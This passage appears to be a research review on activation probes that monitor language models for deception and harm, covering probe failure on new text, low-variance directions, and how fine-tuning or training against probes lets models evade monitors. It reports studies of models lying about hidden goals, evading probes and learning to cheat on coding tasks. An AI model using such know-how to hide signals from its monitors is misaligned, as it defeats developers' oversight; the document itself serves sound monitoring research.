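Ordinary probes are already unreliable on new kinds of text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but on a new one, a probe for Llama 3.1 70B recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into a question about bread. For one dataset, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B labelled only 21% of these requests harmless. That rose to 96% after they paraphrased the requests, so the probe had learned the phrasing.

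Avoiding the leading components might help if they encode such phrasing, as the results on deception suggest they sometimes do. Another remedy is to change the prompt instead of the direction. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that probes transferred better when a prompt asked the model to classify the input, even when the category names were meaningless.

Activations along low-variance directions also tend to vary more in a new sample than in the original one. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms lies 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, so if the standard deviation doubles on new text, the false-alarm rate rises to 12%. A small shift in the average can raise it even more. Moving all harmless activations up by 0.2 barely changes the false-alarm rate along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, but raises it from 1% to 37% along one with a standard deviation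 of 0.1.

Computing the components from a broad mixture of text reduces both problems. The builder can also check the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of text the model handles, such as code, foreign languages and long documents.

### Accuracy that comes from the text or the model's confidence

Dropping directions may reduce detection accuracy less in practice than on a benchmark, because some of what a probe detects is also visible in the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B that reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on test data where the deception was visible in the transcripts or the model's written reasoning. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on familiar data. If a restricted probe scores lower because it no longer picks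 up such clues, a separate monitor that reads the text can make up the loss.

The model's confidence also accounts for part of the signal. Carmichael's probes were meant to predict how wrong a model was about the next token. Across 14 models, controlling for the model's confidence and the length of its activations removed 60.3% of the correlation on average. In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.29. These figures are for prediction errors and may be quite different for deception, but the same check works for any probe.

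Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes in a case where the text couldn't help, using two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the written reasoning removed, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold chosen on its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Activations can therefore reveal deception that the text doesn't, and this is the most important information for a builder to keep. The probe was a small transformer reading six layers, so the result doesn't show which components held the information.

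### Testing accuracy and control together

No published study appears to have measured both the detection accuracy of restricted probes and a model's control over the same probes. Ji-An and colleagues measured control along components without testing how well each would detect misbehaviour. Yoo and Skapars tested detection but not control.

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) provides the closest evidence on how the restriction affects accuracy. It removed leading components from a text classifier's representations, then attacked the classifier by changing the wording of its inputs. With Qwen2.5, removing up to three components made the classifier more robust and kept its accuracy on unaltered text at 91.2%. Removing four or five lowered that accuracy to 87.6% and added little robustness. However, these attacks came from outside the model, and a model that shifts its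 own activations may have quite different abilities from an outside attacker.

A direct comparison would use one model, one property and one set of labelled examples, with components computed from a large and varied collection of text. It would need several probes:

| Probe | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Full activations with an ordinary penalty | What a builder gets without any restriction |
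| Bands of 32 components, starting at ranks 1, 33, 129, 513 and 2,001 | How detection and control change with variance when the number of directions stays the same |
| Everything except the first 32 components | The cost and benefit of a simple cut-off |
| Full activations with a penalty on controllable directions | Whether measuring control works better than ranking by variance |
| A classifier that reads only the text | How much of the detection needs activations |

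The researchers would measure each probe's detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, on familiar and unfamiliar text, while the model behaves normally. They would then ask the model to lower that probe's score, once while producing fixed text and once while choosing its own words, and measure detection again. In the second case, they would have to discard replies in which the model had stopped misbehaving. The probes should also target a property that a reader couldn't determine from the text alone, such as the hidden goals that Hollinsworth and colleagues used.

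The comparison would need about 10,000 harmless cases to set the thresholds, since a 1% false alarm rate would produce only 100 false alarms. With 400 harmful cases, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Testing every probe on the same cases would give more precise estimates of the differences between probes. Monitoring low-variance directions would gain support if the later bands detected more cases than the earlier ones after the model had tried to lower their scores. If the model's control and the detection rate fell at the same rate from band to band, variance would not help in choosing a direction.

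## How training changes which directions are safe to read

The control tests in earlier sections changed only a model's prompts, not its weights. Training changes the weights, so it may move activations along directions that no prompt could. Macaques needed about a week to learn mappings they couldn't use on the first day, and two Olmo models gained control over their activations during training. Low variance along a direction doesn't prevent training from moving activations along it. Activations are harder to move along a direction that the model's behaviour depends on, because moving them makes the model's answers worse.

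### The cost of moving a direction

Suppose training happens to reward a lower monitor score. The reward pushes equally hard on high-variance and low-variance directions, but a shift costs more along some directions than along others. If the activations move a small distance a along w, the model's predictions usually get worse in proportion to a², and the net benefit is

λa − ½ca²

where λ is the strength of the reward and c measures how strongly the predictions depend on the direction. The benefit is greatest at a = λ/c. With λ = 1, that is a shift of 0.1 when c is 10 and a shift of 10 when c is 0.1. If c is zero, the rest of the training objective doesn't resist the shift at all.

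An unused direction can also drift during training even when nothing rewards a lower monitor score, because the drift causes no errors for training to correct. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that a change the output layer barely reads has almost no effect on benchmark or reward model scores, even if the change is large inside the network.

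*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* shows how to calculate c. For a small shift, the predicted probabilities of the next token change by about ½a²(wᵀGw), where the matrix G comes from the model's output weights and its predictions, so c is wᵀGw. In the study's GPT-2 test, moving the final-layer activations along the eight directions with the strongest predicted effect changed the output by 6.0 nats on average (a nat is a unit of difference between probability distributions), compared with 0.56 for random directions and 0.12 for high-variance ones. But in a middle layer, an averaged version of G identified the important directions no better than variance did, because later layers use a direction differently from token to token. Monitors usually read middle layers, so their builders need a more direct test.

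Even if a model depends on a direction, training can make that direction unreliable to monitor by changing the layers that write to it and the layers that read from it at the same time. In principle, one could rotate all of a model's activations and reverse the rotation wherever the network reads them. The outputs would stay the same, but a fixed monitor would read something else. Such a change requires many weights to move together, so dependence still makes it harder for training to remove the information from a direction.

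### Variance and dependence can come apart

Suppose activations vary independently along two directions, a and b, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. One model computes its answer as 5b and another as 0.05a. Both answers have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Direction | Share of variance | Effect of removing it when the answer is 5b | Effect of removing it when the answer is 0.05a |
|---|---|---|---|
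| a | 99.99% | None | The answer stops varying |
| b | 0.01% | The answer stops varying | None |

Principal component analysis ranks the directions identically in both models, but training can change b freely only in the second. In the first, changing b would also change the answer unless the model learned another way to compute it.

In trained networks, too, a feature's share of the variance can be a poor guide to its importance. In *Representation biases* (2025), a network used an easy feature and a hard feature for the same kind of yes-or-no decision, but the easy one explained over 50% of the variance in its activations and the hard one only about 5%. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the eight highest-variance dimensions in the middle blocks of GPT-2. These held about 95% of the variance, but the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens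 it is choosing between, rose from 47 to 3,441. So the discarded directions together mattered a great deal, though any one of them might have mattered very little.

Low-variance directions may still have less influence on average. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how much the multilayer perceptrons shrink activations along about 1,000 directions per layer. They shrank activations more along directions with lower variance, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.88. At one layer, the perceptron shrank activations by about a third along low-variance directions and by less than a fifth along several kinds of high-variance direction. A signal that shrinks sooner has less chance to affect the output, although the study didn't measure that effect.

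Gurnee and colleagues found that probes trimmed to exclude the J-space, the part of an activation that most readily influences what the model writes, hardly responded to instructions. The directions that best resist prompts may therefore be ones that training can alter with little effect on the model's output.

### Testing dependence

The usual test of whether a model depends on a direction is to remove it from the activations, with the same formula that drops a principal component, and check whether the behaviour changes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can add the direction back if it is removed at only one. Derailing, the behaviour being studied, fell from 21 to 9 of 50 replies in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead gave 19 and 23. The model therefore depended on the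 direction for much of this behaviour, but not all of it.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer. Removing a direction can also change the model's first answer, so the study compared only questions the model had answered correctly both with and without the direction. It also removed a direction that had failed earlier checks, to make sure removing a direction wasn't simply damaging the model.

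A good probe direction can fail this test or pass only partly. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth probe's direction at one layer changed the model's behaviour on 18% of statements, compared with 0.7% for removing random features.

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that removing one direction can't show whether a model needs the information a probe reads. If a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, removing that copy leaves (0, y). A new probe can read the second copy, and so can the rest of the network. Jiang found this pattern in small networks that tracked, for example, whether a string had contained an odd number of ones. Removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9% on two of the tasks, and new probes were as accurate as the old ones.

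Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. This approach, called amnesic probing, comes from a peer-reviewed 2021 paper by Elazar and colleagues. In nine of ten combinations of task and network, it reduced accuracy above chance by 78–98%, compared with no more than 4% for equally many random directions, so the networks did need the information. In two larger pretrained models, the procedure rarely removed all of the information, even after 256 directions.

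A model may therefore depend heavily on a property without depending on any one direction that carries it. Boxo and colleagues found many deception directions, which suggests that models may also represent deception in many copies. Training could then remove the copy that a monitor reads without changing the behaviour much.

Removing a low-variance direction changes the activations very little, so the behaviour may stay the same even if the model uses that direction. Jiang interprets the result only if the activations have at least three times as much energy along the probe's direction as along a random one. Most late principal components would not meet that threshold.

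A builder can run a narrower test that doesn't have this problem. For cases with the monitored property, replace the score at the monitored layer with m, the average score of harmless cases:

h′ = h + (m − w · h)w

where w has length 1. If the model goes on misbehaving as before, it could hide the signal from this monitor without giving anything up. Suppose harmful cases score 0.3 along a low-variance direction and harmless ones score 0. The test moves the harmful activations by only 0.3, and if that small move doesn't affect the misbehaviour, the direction has no protection from dependence. If the misbehaviour stops, the direction has some protection, although training might still find another route.

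### What ordinary updates do to a monitor

Monitors can fail after training that has nothing to do with them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, updated the models in 12 ways, and retested the unchanged probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54%, depending on the method.

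The damage varied greatly between monitors. These figures cover all the updates, including quantization:

| Monitor | Cases with a large drop in AUROC | Median loss in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | 7 percentage points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | 10 |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | 12 |
| Unsafe requests among harmless lookalikes | 8% | 3 |

The high-stakes monitor lost the most detection at a strict threshold even though its AUROC seldom fell much, so a builder who checks only AUROC could miss the drop in detection.

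Duan suggests that the personal-information monitor was the most fragile because it relied on lower-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. That would be a reason against monitoring low-variance directions, but Duan didn't measure the variance, and some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled personal information.

A rough calculation shows why the suggestion is plausible. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that activations before and after fine-tuning kept a cosine similarity above 0.96. For an activation of length 100, a cosine of 0.96 still allows a perpendicular shift of 28. Spread evenly over 4,096 directions, that is about 0.44 in each, or more than four standard deviations along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. Real changes won't spread evenly, and a shift that is the same for all texts would make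 only the monitor's threshold wrong. The same study found much larger changes in sparse features (patterns active on few inputs), with similarities as low as 0.557.

The type of training may also matter. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers left 36–92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–19% for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also tended not to change the weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest directions. Those directions describe the weight matrices rather than the activations, so the finding doesn't show which monitors reinforcement learning would disturb.

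### Training against probes

Models fine-tuned against monitors have learned to evade some of them. The evidence so far is more encouraging about whether other monitors can still detect the property being monitored.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to be less harmful or more honest using only probe scores and a penalty for drifting from the original model's general behaviour. For harmfulness, the researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B whose ability to refuse had been removed, and a Mistral 7B model that had never learned to refuse. For honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B. Some runs kept the probes fixed, while others updated them after every training step.

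With fixed probes, harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the models fully satisfied the probes. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, and Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. But the harmfulness models rarely refused outright, and often answered a harmless version of the request or produced broken text.

The researchers didn't set aside a separate group of probes before training. Their check was to fit new linear probes to the trained models and test them on examples that the probes hadn't seen:

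| Property | AUROC before training | AUROC of new probes after training with updated probes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85–0.87 |
| Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |

The properties stayed readable during training, but along different directions. The updated harmfulness probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees, so a builder who had kept the original direction could have been reading something unrelated.

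A small drop in AUROC can also mean a larger drop in detection. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85 cuts the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate from 25% to 19%. The main check used labelled texts from existing datasets, so it shows that the models still represented harmful and harmless text differently, but not that a monitor would catch a trained model hiding its own misbehaviour. On the benchmark that measured honesty under pressure, new probes reached an AUROC of only 0.69–0.72, though they had reached only 0.73 before training.

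The study also shows that two models can depend on different directions for similar behaviour. Removing the refusal directions from the standard Llama 3 8B raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76. The same procedure changed the harmfulness of the models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07. Those models hardly ever refused explicitly, so it makes sense that removing refusal directions had little effect on them.

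Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model against some toxicity probes and tested it with others that they had trained independently. The held-out probes stayed accurate when probe scores decided which of two answers the model should prefer, but they did much worse when an ordinary text classifier decided instead. When a probe penalty was added to supervised fine-tuning, the model partly evaded the probes. New probes were highly accurate again in both cases, but toxicity is easy to see in the text, so the result may not carry over to deception.

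### Keeping the monitor out of training

The main reason to keep a monitor out of the training signal is to preserve it as an independent check. Neel Nanda's *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) describes this as using interpretability as a test set, but argues that researchers should still study the alternatives. Nanda worries most about methods that regularly retrain the probe, since these might produce models that no probe can read easily. This mostly did not happen in the experiments with updated probes, but they lasted only 30 to 50 steps, and some later layers did become harder to monitor when the researchers refitted the probe from scratch after each step.

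Keeping a probe out of training isn't enough if training uses a similar probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a LessWrong literature review, recommends keeping some measures that are uncorrelated with whatever the training optimises. A monitor can also affect training indirectly. If a developer discards every version of the model that triggers the monitor and trains another, the process selects for versions that don't trigger it, whatever the reason.

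The rule also has a drawback, because probes can be useful training signals. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports that training with probes reduced hallucinations and that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. A builder who wants this benefit could train with one set of probes and reserve others for monitoring that use different data, layers and directions.

### Refitting after updates

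Refitting a probe usually works because training tends to change the direction that represents a property rather than remove the property from the activations. In Duan's tests, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another method took less work and needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

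A map that is accurate overall could still have errors that are large relative to the tiny spread along a low-variance direction, so the builder should check the monitor's score as well as the overall fit. Because refitting can also pull a probe back towards directions the model controls, the builder has to recompute the principal components, the control penalty and the threshold along with the weights.

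The examples used to train a probe also need updating as the model changes. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe penalty, taught models to cheat on coding tasks. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, including for probes trained after the reinforcement learning. A new probe trained on examples of the cheating reached 1.00. Refitting on an old dataset might therefore miss a new form of misbehaviour, and the builder can't collect examples of it until someone has noticed it.

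*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted activations three to five times as far on prompts related to the new training as on neutral ones. So if a model has been newly trained on medical questions, its monitor needs to be tested on medical questions, even if it still works well on everyday requests.

### Measuring control again

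Refitting a probe after training gives it a new direction in a model with new weights, so the old control results no longer apply. An unchanged probe also needs a new test, because training may have made the model better at following instructions about its activations. The builder should repeat the free-text and fixed-text tests for each version of the model, then the dependence test, since training can change its result too.

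Rechecking monitors takes time, so a developer with many of them may need to decide which to check first. Duan trained a predictor to estimate which monitors an update would damage. When only 30% of the monitors could be rechecked, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did. But it had little advantage on a model it hadn't seen, and it predicted losses in monitor accuracy, not changes in how well the model can control what the monitors read.

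A new control test also measures only how the current version responds to the tester's prompts. It can't predict how the next round of training will affect the direction. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in one version might grow to two in the next, with no change in the variance along the direction to alert the builder.
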